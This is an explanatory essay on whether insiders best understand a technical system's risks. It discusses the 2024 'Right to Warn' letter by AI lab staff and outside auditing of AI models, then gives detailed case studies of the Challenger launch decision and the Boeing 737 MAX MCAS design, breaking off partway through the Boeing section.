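# Insider Knowledge and AI Safety Warnings: Do the People Who Build a System Know Its Risks Best?

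## The claim that builders know a system's risks best

An insider is someone who works on or with a technical system inside the organisation that makes it, whether as a designer, tester, operator or safety researcher. Insiders have warned of danger in many industries, most famously before the space shuttle Challenger was lost in 1986, and people at AI companies now warn about the models they build. Such warnings rest on the claim that the people closest to a system see its dangers sooner, or more clearly, than anyone outside.

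The best-known document of this kind in AI is an open letter of 4 June 2024, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Thirteen people signed it, eleven from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and two from Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind. Seven gave their names, and six signed anonymously, including every signer still employed at OpenAI. The signers did not all do the same work. Daniel Kokotajlo had been a researcher in OpenAI's governance division and William Saunders a research engineer, NZ Herald reported. The eminent computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

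The signers listed risks ranging from deeper inequality to the loss of control of autonomous systems and possibly human extinction. They argued that AI companies hold much non-public information about what their systems can do, how well the safeguards work and how large the various risks are. The companies, they wrote, have only weak duties to share any of it with governments, none to share it with the public, and strong financial reasons to avoid oversight. Current and former staff are therefore "among the few people who can hold them accountable to the public". The signers asked companies to drop agreements that forbid criticism over risk, set up an anonymous channel to the board, regulators and an independent body, support open criticism, and not punish staff who go public after other routes have failed.

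This is a claim to have facts that others lack, which is not quite a claim to judge those facts better. The legal researchers Bullock and Arnold (2025) go further in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, writing that often only the people who helped to create a model will have both the information and the expertise to identify its risks. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which the state's governor requested, accept that developers have distinctive insight into their technology, but call developers on their own "simply inadequate at fully understanding the technology", especially its risks. By the autumn of 2026, when AI staff were warning again and some were resigning, Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) described the difficulty that the people with the clearest view of how fast AI is advancing also have the strongest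 incentives to keep racing.

### The claim, step by step

An insider's word about a system's risks deserves special weight only if four conditions hold. The insider must see more than outsiders do, and what they see must bear on how the system could fail. They must also be able to tell a danger from the ordinary problems of any project, and they must report it truthfully.

Bullock and Arnold describe a hypothetical case in which all of this holds. A company trains a model that outperforms its rivals' models. A routine internal safety test shows that the model's safeguards are easy to bypass and that it will then plan and carry out cyberattacks that the testers believe would cripple critical infrastructure. Under pressure to release the model, the company adds protections that its staff think are easy to get around and publicly misstates the test results. An employee confidentially reports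 the real results to a government agency.

The claim would not hold if the story were slightly different. An employee on another team that never sees the test would still be an insider, but he would know no more about this danger than a reader of the company's announcements. The harm may also appear first among users. Bommasani and colleagues observe that citizens, journalists, academics and civil society groups are often the first to identify how a technology has harmed people.

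An employee can know a great deal about how a system is built without knowing about a particular risk. For example, an engineer who keeps long training runs from crashing may know the training infrastructure intimately but have learned nothing about whether the finished model will help a hacker.

People who know a system's faults can still misjudge how serious they are. Testers find faults in every model, and most don't matter much. How serious a fault is depends on how often it appears, who could exploit it and what other safeguards exist. In the hypothetical, the testers *believe* the attacks would be devastating, but no one has carried one out. People who work with a system every day may be alarmed by something harmless, or grow so used to a fault that they stop seeing it as one.

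Finally, the employee may judge correctly and still say nothing. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) gives several reasons why AI staff might censor themselves even when speaking to an outside reviewer: they may share in the rewards when a model ships or the company's value rises, evidence that the company knew of a harm could expose it to a negligence suit, and confidentiality agreements make people nervous. Some do not know where to take a concern. One insider told interviewers for *Call on AI Companies*, a campaign for published whistleblowing policies, that it felt uncomfortable even to ask about the company's procedures.

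The record of past whistleblowers bears on that reluctance. Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies*, took a random sample from public lists of notable cases between 1978 and 2020, across 15 industries. Employers or others retaliated in 57 to 67 per cent of the cases, and at least 87 per cent of the whistleblowers appeared to act at least partly from moral motives. At least 90 per cent worked for the organisation they exposed. (Erin Brockovich was one of two clear exceptions.)

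That last figure doesn't prove that insiders know best, because the sample includes only people whose reports succeeded, as Beri and Baker point out. Someone who raised a false alarm, a warning of a danger that was absent or much smaller than stated, would not be on the lists, so the sample cannot show how often insiders are right. The most common wrongdoing in the sample was also fraud, which its perpetrators already know about, while a hazard in a new machine may be unknown to everyone.

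Legal protection for whistleblowers helps insiders report honestly but does little to help outsiders see what insiders see. Giving outsiders access to company information narrows that gap, but neither measure makes anyone better at judging how dangerous a system is.

### Five things an insider may know

An insider may know the system's design, its test and incident records, how the organisation really works, versions the public has never seen, and where the technology is heading. The kind of knowledge determines how much of the insider's advantage would remain if the company gave outsiders access.

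Outsiders can learn a system's design if they are given permission. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) distinguishes three kinds of access: asking a model questions and reading its answers; examining its inner workings; and reading the code, data and documents behind it, including the company's own test findings. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), stronger access brings an auditor closer to being able to rebuild the system from scratch, leaving aside the resources needed. An outsider who could do that would have nearly all the knowledge that the designers could write down.

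Test and incident records are even easier to share with outsiders, since they are already documents, and an auditor who reads a damning result learns the same thing from it as an employee does. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) lists what a company could give an auditor, including test questions, scoring rules, logs of the model's outputs and internal incident reports.

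It is harder to show outsiders how the organisation works in practice, such as whether anyone stops a release when a test goes badly and whose objections get overruled. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors read board minutes and email threads in which staff escalated a problem, conduct interviews, attend meetings and even have casual conversations. At the lowest of their four levels of audit, which they equate with the best current practice, auditors take the company's statements largely at face value and cannot detect a gap between what the documents prescribe and what people do. The next level can expose such gaps, but only in the areas the auditors examine, and it takes months and might cost a million dollars or more. An employee who has worked there for three years has already learned much of this on the job, at least about her own part of the company.

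Insiders have a head start in learning about unreleased systems. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) points out that the most advanced systems exist first inside the companies that make them, and a company may keep some of them for internal use only. But companies can give outsiders access. In early 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, an independent evaluator, access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning, along with non-public information on how staff used and monitored AI. The companies kept control of the arrangement. Under the terms set out in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), any company could withdraw silently before approving the release of its information, and each could redact what it had shared.

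Knowledge of where the technology is heading is part record and part forecast. The record includes the results of the latest training run, and METR also received information on the pace of progress. The forecast concerns machines that do not yet exist, so neither insiders nor outsiders can know it as fact. Warnings can therefore be of two kinds. A specific warning names a particular way the system can go wrong and gives the evidence, so that others can check it. A forecast warning concerns future systems, and present evidence can support it without settling it. A bill before Congress in 2025 draws a similar distinction. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect staff who tell the authorities about a "substantial and specific" danger, and Bullock and Arnold expect that it would probably not cover fears of highly speculative future harm.

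### Tacit knowledge and opaque systems

Some knowledge stays with insiders even when nobody is hiding it. The philosopher Michael Polanyi described this tacit knowledge with the remark that "we can know more than we can tell". *Tacit Knowledge as Factor*, an essay on the CIA's website, quotes him to explain why reading a scientific paper is no substitute for experience. A mechanic, for example, can hear that an engine is about to fail without being able to say what in the sound indicates it. Much of the hands-on knowledge people gain by building, testing or running a system is tacit. It may be perfectly good knowledge, but the mechanic will struggle to persuade an owner who can't hear the problem, because outsiders find it hard to tell a trained ear from a groundless hunch.

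A language model is opaque, meaning that even its makers cannot explain or predict its behaviour from its parts. Engineers designing a bridge choose each beam and cable, calculate the load it will carry, and can usually say which part would give way first and why. They make mistakes, but their drawings record the reasons for the structure. The makers of a language model choose a general architecture, collect a vast body of text and start a training procedure that adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the model predicts text well. Further training then rewards some kinds of answer over others. Nobody picks the individual weights, and nobody can tell from them why the model flatters one user and refuses another. In *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, the law professor Katyal (2019) likewise argues that reading a learning algorithm's code explains little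 until someone feeds in data and watches what happens.

If a model's design does not reveal its behaviour, its designer lacks the advantage that a bridge engineer has and must learn what the model does by testing it, as an outsider would. There are also far more outsiders to do the testing. Bommasani and colleagues count that scale, thousands of willing testers against a company's own team, among the chief strengths of outside assessment. But experience matters more when the design explains little, and the insiders' remaining advantage is mostly that they can gain it under better conditions. They can test the model earlier, without safeguards and with access to its inner workings. Casper and colleagues note that such access allows stronger attacks on a model and a fuller interpretation of it.

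### The missing evidence of 2024

The most obvious objection to the Right to Warn letter is that it gives few details, and the journalist Casey Newton raised it within a day in Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024). In the accompanying newspaper coverage, Kokotajlo made only one specific complaint, that some employees believed Microsoft had released a new version of OpenAI's GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without proper testing, and Microsoft denied it. Newton criticized people who sign such letters for failing to connect their alarm to the products and decisions of their own companies.

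Newton also reported the signers' reply that their agreements forbade them to say more. The journalist Kelsey Piper, whom the software developer Simon Willison (2024) quoted that May, had seen OpenAI's exit agreement, which barred former staff for life from criticising the company. Those who refused to sign could lose vested shares probably worth millions of dollars. But twelve days before the letter appeared, OpenAI released most former employees from the ban and promised not to cancel their shares, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). They still had to keep company secrets, so a former employee could now call OpenAI reckless but could not publish the test result that would show it.

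The reply explains why insiders stay silent, but it doesn't show what they know. If both were gagged, an insider with damning evidence and one with only a bad feeling would have signed the same letter. The signers were mainly asking for the right to give warnings about particular models, and Newton thought they should have it.

Whether insiders who do speak turn out to know better is a matter for cases, and the fair way to compare them is to ask the same five questions of each:

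1. What did the insider know: a design flaw, a test result, a habit of the organisation, an unreleased version, or a view of the future?
2. How did they know it: from hands-on work, from documents, or from colleagues?
3. Could an outsider have known it, either from public evidence or with inside access to the models and records?
4. Was the warning right, both about the danger and about its size?
5. Could the insider show it to others, in a form that someone without their experience could check?

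## The Challenger launch of 1986

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off on 28 January 1986, and all seven people on board died. The evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the shuttle's solid-fuel booster rockets, had advised NASA not to launch in the cold. Their managers overruled them. No other case has done as much to promote the idea that insiders know best, although it is famous because the warning came true. The main record is the 1986 report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, usually called the Rogers Commission after its chairman, William Rogers. The commission questioned the engineers and managers within weeks of the accident.

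### The joint and the cold

Each booster reached the launch site as four steel segments packed with propellant, and crews stacked them there. A lip around the bottom of each segment slotted into a groove around the top of the one below. Engineers called these connections field joints, and each booster had three. Two rubber O-rings, each a little over a quarter of an inch thick, ran around every joint to keep the burning gas inside, and a layer of putty shielded them from the heat. The inner, or primary, ring sealed the joint, and the secondary ring was a backup.

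At ignition, the rising pressure pushed on the putty, and the air trapped behind the putty forced the primary ring into the gap between the two metal parts. The same pressure also bent the joint, which widened the gap. Thiokol had calculated that the gap would narrow, but a test in 1977 proved the company wrong. According to the Commission, the gap began to open at ignition and was fully open after six-tenths of a second. A ring squashed into its groove therefore had to spring back quickly enough to stay in contact with the metal.

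Cold rubber springs back slowly. The Commission found that a squeezed O-ring was five times more responsive at 75°F than at 30°F. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who worked on the seals, said that using a cold ring was like shoving a brick into a crack instead of a sponge. In 1985 Thiokol tested rings on the bench, moving the metal away from them at roughly the speed at which a real joint opens. At 100°F the ring stayed in contact. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact when the test ended after ten minutes. The test left out the gas pressure that helps push a ring into place, so it showed that cold made a leak more likely, but not that a real joint would leak at 50°F.

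Engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the booster contract, saw that the joint was weak before Thiokol's engineers did. The Commission found that they had objected to the design years before the shuttle flew. Leon Ray of Marshall wrote in October 1977 that leaving the design unchanged was unacceptable, and a memo he drafted the following January warned of "hot gas leaks and resulting catastrophic failure". Ray also visited two O-ring manufacturers, and staff at one thought the gap in the joint was larger than any in their experience. Thiokol did not accept that the tests pointed to a serious problem. The customer's engineers judged this risk better than the builder's, using test results that Thiokol also had.

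### From the cold flight to the July memo

The flight that alarmed Boisjoly took off on 24 January 1985, after a cold spell that Florida could expect once in a century. The air had warmed to 64°F by launch, but the O-rings had reached only 53°F by calculation, according to Robison, Boisjoly, Hoeker and Young (2002), a later defence of the engineers that Boisjoly co-wrote. When he inspected the recovered boosters, he found the grease between the rings burnt black along a 110-degree arc of one joint and an 80-degree arc of another.

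Engineers call this blow-by, meaning that hot gas had got past the primary ring before it sealed. In the erosion they had previously seen in field joints, a jet of gas had eaten into a ring that was already sealed. Blow-by was worse because it burned the ring away much faster, and did so before the ring had closed the gap.

Two weeks later Thiokol told Marshall that the cold had made blow-by more likely and that the next flight might suffer the same damage. The company concluded that the condition was "not desirable but is acceptable". When NASA's top officials reviewed the next flight later that month, nobody presented anything about temperature.

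In June, engineers took apart a nozzle joint from an April flight, nearer the exhaust end of the booster. Its primary ring had never sealed, and the gas had started to eat into the secondary ring. On 31 July Boisjoly wrote to Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering. He warned that if the same thing happened in a field joint, it would be a "jump ball" whether the joint held, because the secondary ring could not keep up with the opening gap. Failure, he wrote, would be "a catastrophe of the highest order". He asked for a dedicated team to fix the seal.

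This warning was specific, though it concerned the backup seal and not cold weather. Lund announced a task force in August, but its members soon complained that other departments were holding them up. In October one of the managers involved, Robert Ebeling, began a report to his superior with the word "HELP!" By then, managers from Thiokol and Marshall had told NASA headquarters that the joint needed urgent work but that the shuttle could safely keep flying.

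### The night before the launch

On the afternoon of 27 January 1986, Ebeling heard that the temperature at the launch site might fall to 18°F overnight and called his colleagues together. That evening the engineers in Utah faxed their charts to NASA and discussed them by telephone with managers at Marshall and at the Kennedy Space Center in Florida. Lund presented their conclusion that NASA should not launch until the O-rings were at least 53°F, the coldest they had been on any previous flight.

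NASA staff asked Boisjoly to quantify his concern. "I couldn't quantify it. I had no data to quantify it," he told the Commission, though he had insisted that the cold was "away from goodness". Someone on the call pointed out that a flight at 75°F the previous October had also had soot behind the primary rings. Boisjoly answered that he had seen the soot from the cold flight himself, and that it was blacker and covered far more of the joint. When NASA staff asked again for data, he said he and his colleague Arnold Thompson had been trying since October to get more measurements of how cold affected the rings.

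Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project at Marshall, objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, and that the rule might ground the shuttle until April. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against it. Some evidence supported them. A booster had fired on the ground at 40°F without damage to its seals, and O-rings had sealed in two laboratory tests at 30°F. But technicians had smoothed the putty in ground-test boosters by hand, which they could not do for a flight, and the laboratory tests did not use a real joint.

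Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at Kennedy, made a simpler argument. He understood that the booster was qualified only between 40°F and 90°F, so he could see why NASA might dispute the 53°F limit but not why it would accept a launch below 40°F. Mulloy replied that the 40°F limit applied to the average temperature of the propellant. McDonald called this asinine, because that much propellant would barely cool in several hours at 100 below zero. This exchange is one of the few parts of the argument that an outsider could have judged on the spot, because following it required no intuition about rubber seals.

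Thiokol's managers asked to leave the call for five minutes and stayed off it for thirty. Thompson sketched the joint for them again, and Boisjoly showed them his photographs of the soot. Both stopped when they felt that no one was listening. Jerry Mason, the most senior manager present, then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and four managers made the decision among themselves. They returned to the call and said that the cold was a concern, that the data were inconclusive and that Thiokol recommended launching. A NASA manager asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke up.

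The officials with the final say over the launch never heard about the argument. The Commission concluded that Thiokol's management had changed its position at Marshall's urging "in order to accommodate a major customer", although Mason said that NASA's remarks had made little difference to him.

On the morning of the launch, the air was 36°F, and the coldest part of the joint that failed was 28°F, give or take five degrees. Cameras recorded smoke from the joint within seven-tenths of a second of ignition. Flame appeared there at about 58 seconds and then breached the shuttle's main fuel tank.

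### Adding the undamaged flights

The engineers could have made a stronger case from flight records alone. Before Challenger, seven flights had come back with damage to a field joint, and their O-ring temperatures at launch were 53, 57, 58, 63, 70, 70 and 75°F. Damage seems to occur at any temperature in this list, and that is how the participants compared the flights that night, as the Commission found. The list says nothing about how often a flight at each temperature came back unharmed. The answer changes when those flights go in:

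| O-ring temperature at launch | Flights | Flights with field-joint damage |
|---|---|---|
| 63°F or below | 4 | 4 |
| 66°F or above | 20 | 3 |

One of the twenty warmer flights lost its boosters at sea, so nobody knows the state of its seals. Among the other 23 flights, all four of the coldest had seal damage, compared with 3 of the 19 warmer ones. If temperature made no difference and the seven damaged flights were distributed at random, the chance that they would include all four of the coldest is 35 in 8,855, or about 1 in 250.

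The effect of temperature remains after accounting for a change in how crews tested the field joints for leaks. From early 1984 they used a higher air pressure, which blew holes in the putty and let hot gas through to the rings. All four cold flights came after that change, so the higher pressure could have explained their damage. But among the fifteen flights tested at that pressure, all four cold ones had damage, compared with two of the eleven warm ones.

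The contrast is weaker if damage to the nozzle joints also counts, because ten of the nineteen warm flights then had damage. An analyst would have had to know that the field joint was the dangerous one because its backup seal was less reliable. Thiokol's engineers knew this and had said so in August 1985.

Damage is still not disaster. In 1989 the statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley estimated how likely a catastrophic failure had been. They used the 23 flights with known results and fitted a logistic curve, which gives a probability of damage, *p*, at each temperature, *T*:

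*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*a* + *bT*))

The statisticians estimated *a* and *b* from the data, then estimated how often damage would lead to complete joint failure. They put the chance of a catastrophic field-joint failure at at least 13 per cent at 31°F, the joint temperature that the Commission lists for Challenger, and at about 2 per cent at 60°F. By these estimates, waiting for a warmer day would have removed most of the risk.

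The estimate of 13 per cent is rough. It assumes the curve keeps its shape down to 31°F, but no shuttle had flown with its rings below 53°F. It also treats the six field joints on a flight as failing independently, although they shared the same weather. And no field joint had yet failed completely, so the chance of damage leading to disaster could not be estimated by counting past disasters. The lesson about missing data is more certain, and a University of Waterloo course sheet uses the statisticians' paper to teach it.

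### One in a hundred or one in 100,000

Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Commission, asked people across the programme how likely a shuttle was to be lost on any one flight. *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, his appendix to the Commission's report, gives the working engineers' estimate as roughly 1 in 100 and the managers' as 1 in 100,000. At the managers' figure, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one. Feynman suggested that the managers were either reassuring the government to keep their funding or were badly out of touch with their own engineers. The shuttle eventually flew 135 missions and lost two, so the engineers' estimate was much closer, even though NASA redesigned the joint after Challenger.

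In other organisations too, managers are more confident than engineers, but working closely with the hardware did not always make people cautious. The shuttle's main engines worked perfectly on Challenger's last flight, but estimates of their chance of failure varied widely. NASA's management put it at 1 in 100,000. Among the engineers, those at the manufacturer, Rocketdyne, were the most confident, at 1 in 10,000. Marshall's engineers said 1 in 300, and an independent engineer who consulted for NASA said 1 or 2 in 100.

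A good estimate of the boosters' failure rate did not require hands-on knowledge. The range safety officer, Louis Ullian, had counted past rocket flights and found that 121 out of nearly 2,900 had failed. Feynman allowed for the early flights of new designs and for the extra care taken with a crewed vehicle, and judged that a failure rate somewhat below 1 in 100 might be achievable for each rocket, but probably not 1 in 1,000. It took people who knew the joint to identify the O-rings as the weak point and recognize that the cold made them worse, because counting failures could not reveal either fact.

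### The quarrel over the charts

Edward Tufte, an expert on the visual display of data, argued in *Visual Explanations* (1997) that the engineers could have prevented the launch with a single good graph. They had sent NASA thirteen charts, but by a count that Tufte cites, only one showed launch temperatures alongside O-ring damage. Tufte drew the missing graph, plotting a damage score for every flight against its temperature, and it shows damage rising steeply as temperature falls. If the engineers had produced it, he wrote, "no one would have dared to risk the Challenger in such cold weather". He also blamed them for stressing blow-by over erosion. The October flight at 75°F had blow-by but no erosion, so stressing blow-by gave NASA a counterexample.

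Robison and colleagues reply that Tufte misunderstood what data the engineers had and what they feared. The engineers did not know the temperatures at all the earlier launches, although they had tried to find out, so they could not have drawn his graph. They feared blow-by, and his graph plots the wrong effect. It also mixes air temperatures with O-ring temperatures, which could differ greatly, as they did in January 1985.

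Boisjoly was defending his own conduct, but his point about blow-by is strong. Smoke came out of Challenger's joint almost at ignition because gas got past a ring that had not sealed in time, as he had feared. The missing temperatures are also a fair defence of the engineers as individuals, but they do not make the argument presented that night any stronger. The Commission's count uses O-ring temperatures, includes blow-by and still shows the pattern. Tufte was right that the complete record supported a better argument than the one NASA heard.

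The graph might not have stopped the launch, though Tufte was confident it would have. It would have given the managers reason to expect more damage in the cold, but they already accepted some damage. Mason recalled that during the break they had discussed tests in which O-rings still sealed with an eighth of an inch cut out of them, more than twice the deepest erosion yet found in a field joint. A manager who trusted that margin could have seen the graph and still approved the launch.

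### How damage became acceptable

The engineers had helped to create that confidence. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan found that engineers and managers alike had come to treat damage to the seals as tolerable, through a series of decisions that each looked reasonable to the people making them. She rejected the popular story that reckless managers had overridden engineers who had always known better. She called the process the normalisation of deviance. An unexpected fault appears, engineers analyse it and decide that it is safe within certain limits, and the next flight returns intact. Everyone then comes to expect the fault, and the next, slightly worse one is accepted in the same way.

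The Commission's record fits Vaughan's account closely. At first nobody expected hot gas to touch the O-rings. The second shuttle flight, in 1981, came back with 0.053 inches burnt out of one, and Thiokol studied the cause and carried on. It later calculated that erosion could reach at most 0.090 inches and found that a ring would still seal with 0.095 inches missing, a margin of about five per cent. In 1985 the nozzle ring that never sealed lost 0.171 inches, nearly twice the calculated maximum. Marshall responded with a formal constraint on launches, which Mulloy waived for every flight up to and including Challenger.

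Feynman objected to claiming a safety margin for a part that was never supposed to burn. He argued that a crack a third of the way through a beam in a new bridge shows that the design is faulty, not that the bridge has a safety factor of three.

Some of the people who fought the launch had gone along with this reasoning. In December 1985 McDonald signed a letter asking Marshall to close the O-ring problem in its tracking system, although the task force had not yet found a fix. Brian Russell, the Thiokol engineer who had prepared the request, told the Commission he did it "Because I was asked to do it." Ebeling thought Thiokol should stop shipping boosters, but admitted that he had not told the right people. Even Boisjoly's main chart at the teleconference included the rationale for continuing to fly. He had copied it unchanged from an earlier presentation.

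Vaughan's finding also helps explain why the engineers objected when they did. Boisjoly told the Commission that he had been comfortable flying under normal conditions, "normal being within the data base we had". He and his colleagues had come to accept damaged seals at temperatures they had seen before. This launch would be more than twenty degrees colder, so they could no longer rely on that experience. Their managers applied the old reasoning to the new conditions, which the engineers refused to do.

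### The demand for proof

Thiokol normally had to satisfy NASA that its boosters were ready to launch. Lund told the Commission that on the night before the Challenger launch, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready". He did not notice until days later that the roles had switched, though Boisjoly had felt it during the call. NASA's managers did not see it that way, and Hardy described the discussion as much like those before many earlier flights.

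Feynman showed at the hearing why the engineers could not have met such a demand. He asked Boisjoly whether he had been looking for proof that the seal would fail, and Boisjoly said yes. Feynman pointed out that five of Challenger's six field joints held, so anyone who had proved that they would all fail would have been wrong. The same difficulty appears in the statisticians' later estimate of a 13 per cent chance of catastrophe, which was an excellent reason to wait for a warmer day but also meant that the launch would probably have gone well.

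The engineers' knowledge came partly from documents and tests that others could have read, but hardly anyone outside the booster programme had access to them. John Young, the chief of NASA's astronaut office, spoke afterwards of "the secret seal, which no one that we know knew about". Within months of getting the records, the Commission set out the temperature pattern more clearly than Thiokol had in a year. The records showed less clearly how the soot from the January flight differed from the soot from the October flight, which Boisjoly had learned by examining the boosters himself. His photographs showed the black grease, but they could not persuade others to trust his judgement of it over the evidence from the October flight, which launched at 75°F.

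The engineers also did not know exactly where the danger began. Their limit of 53°F came from the coldest previous launch, and no test had shown that joints became unsafe just below it. They were right that cold would slow the rings and let gas through, and that this could destroy the shuttle. But they could not quantify the risk, and their managers took that as grounds to launch.

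## The Boeing 737 MAX

Two nearly new Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months, killing all 346 people on board. Lion Air flight 610 fell into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 hit the ground on 10 March 2019, six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa. In both cases, false readings from a sensor caused flight-control software to push the nose down repeatedly until the pilots could not recover. The Challenger engineers had at least understood their seal and agreed that the launch should wait, whereas at Boeing different people each knew part of the danger.

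The House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) gives the fullest account of who knew what. The investigation took 18 months and drew on about 600,000 pages of records. The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report, and its Republicans called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. But much of its evidence is Boeing's own emails and design documents, which are harder to dismiss than the committee's conclusions.

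### A small correction that grew

In 2011 Boeing decided to put larger engines on the existing 737 to compete with a more fuel-efficient Airbus. The aircraft sat too low to the ground for them, so engineers mounted the engines further forward and higher. This changed how the aircraft handled at a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that angle grows too large, the wings lose lift and the aircraft stalls. In one manoeuvre that regulators require, pilots felt the control column slacken when its resistance should have changed smoothly.

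Boeing's solution was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS. When the measured angle was too high, the software moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. The MAX had two angle sensors, one on each side of the nose, but MCAS used only one per flight, alternating between them. If that sensor wrongly showed a high angle, MCAS would push the nose down even when the aircraft was flying normally.

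CNN later searched a public database and found at least 216 reports since 2004 of such sensors failing or needing repair, replacement or adjustment. Boeing had already built a safer MCAS for a military tanker. That version used at least two sensors, moved the stabiliser only once per activation and had less power. Pilots could also stop it by pulling back on the column.

The first MCAS design for the MAX was also modest. It could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees, and only at high speed in unusual manoeuvres. In March 2016, after test pilots found that the aircraft handled badly near a stall at lower speeds, Boeing let MCAS work at those speeds and move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees. It could also activate repeatedly. Indonesian investigators later found in a simulator that if the pilot did not respond to two activations, the control column became too heavy to move. MCAS activated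 more than 20 times on the Lion Air flight and four times on the Ethiopian one.

### Four seconds

Boeing accepted a single sensor because of an assumption about pilots. Engineers grade each possible failure by its consequences. They call a failure "catastrophic" if they expect it to kill several people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. Under guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, no single fault should be able to cause a catastrophic failure. Engineers may provide less backup against failures with lower grades.

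Boeing assumed that pilots would treat an unwanted MCAS activation as a runaway stabiliser, a familiar fault in which the motor moves the stabiliser when it should not. Pilots learn to respond by flipping two switches that cut the motor's power, and the FAA presumes in its guidance that they will do so within four seconds. On that assumption, the failure ranked below catastrophic and MCAS did not need a second sensor.

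An international panel of aviation regulators later found no studies to support the reaction times in the guidance. The real failure was also more confusing than the one pilots had practised. The false reading that triggered MCAS also set off the stall warning, which shakes the control column, and produced wrong airspeed and altitude displays. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US air accidents, found that Boeing had not tested how pilots would respond to all these alerts at once.

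In November 2012, a Boeing engineer questioned the assumption that pilots would react quickly, in an email to two test pilots about recent simulator sessions. One pilot, with good teamwork in the cockpit, had dealt with a runaway stabiliser in about four seconds. The other had taken more than ten and found the result "catastrophic". The engineer asked whether to grade the failure as hazardous or, on "the assumption that not all pilots will recognize it quickly enough", as catastrophic, which is one step higher. Under FAA guidance, a catastrophic grade would have ruled out relying on one sensor.

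The email shows that Boeing had reason to doubt its assumption six years before the first crash, as Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds* points out. Two pilots are too few to show how pilots in general react, and they faced the original MCAS rather than the stronger version, but the result was a good reason to test more crews. Instead, Boeing recorded the result in six versions of an internal design document between 2015 and 2018, with almost the same wording before and after the change to MCAS. The committee found no sign that anyone had told the FAA, and no rule specifically required Boeing to do so.

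### The questions of 2015 and 2016

In December 2015 another engineer asked by email, "Are we vulnerable to single AOA [angle of attack] sensor failures". The engineer worked in the division that designed MCAS, according to the committee leaders DeFazio and Larsen, and was also an authorised representative, a Boeing employee who does certification work on the FAA's behalf. The engineer correctly identified the weak point, but raised it as a question and did not claim to know that the design was dangerous.

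More questions followed in June 2016, when a test pilot found the stronger MCAS working against his attempts to adjust the stabiliser in slow flight. On 15 June an engineer asked what would happen if the angle reading was faulty. A colleague wrongly replied that "MCAS shuts down immediately". The next day another engineer asked whether the repeated activation was a safety issue. The answer was no, except that a pilot could fight MCAS and gradually end up with the stabiliser far out of position, which is what happened in both crashes.

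Boeing staff met on 22 June to settle these matters. They discussed a sensor stuck on a high reading, but concluded that MCAS's effect would be "small in comparison" with the reactions of other systems and that MCAS needed no redesign. Boeing later told the committee that the technical experts and pilots who considered the problem had expected crews to manage it with familiar techniques.

Divided knowledge cannot fully explain this decision, because the people at the meeting considered both a false reading and its effect on MCAS but misjudged how serious the combination was. After the first crash, Boeing told the FAA that its experts had thought repeated activations were no worse than a single activation. Their reasoning was in an email summary of the meeting but not in the formal certification records, where a regulator might have challenged it.

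### The chief technical pilot

Mark Forkner, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737, dealt with the FAA over manuals and pilot training. Boeing wanted pilots of the previous 737 to be able to fly the MAX without simulator training. It had agreed to pay Southwest Airlines $1 million per aircraft if the airline's pilots could not fly the two models interchangeably. In 2013, Boeing employees planned to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an existing system, because presenting it as new might mean "greater certification and training impact". Some of the ignorance about MCAS outside Boeing was therefore a foreseeable result of company policy.

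On the morning of 30 March 2016, Keith Leverkuhn, who ran the MAX programme, and Michael Teal, its chief project engineer, approved the stronger version of MCAS. A few hours later Forkner asked the FAA to let Boeing remove MCAS from the pilots' manual, on the grounds that it "only operates WAY outside of the normal operating envelope". That was a fair description of the old version. The FAA official who agreed did not know about the stronger version, and the committee could not establish whether Forkner did.

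Forkner's chat messages from November 2016 suggest that when he argued in March that pilots could safely ignore MCAS, he did not yet know it had been changed and was relying on an outdated description. He told a colleague that MCAS was "running rampant" in the simulator at low speed, and that he had therefore "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". His lawyer said that the simulator had been malfunctioning, and in 2022 a jury acquitted him of defrauding Boeing's customers. The Daily Herald reported that in other messages from 2016, Forkner referred to using "Jedi mind tricks" to persuade foreign regulators and airlines to leave MCAS out of their manuals and training too.

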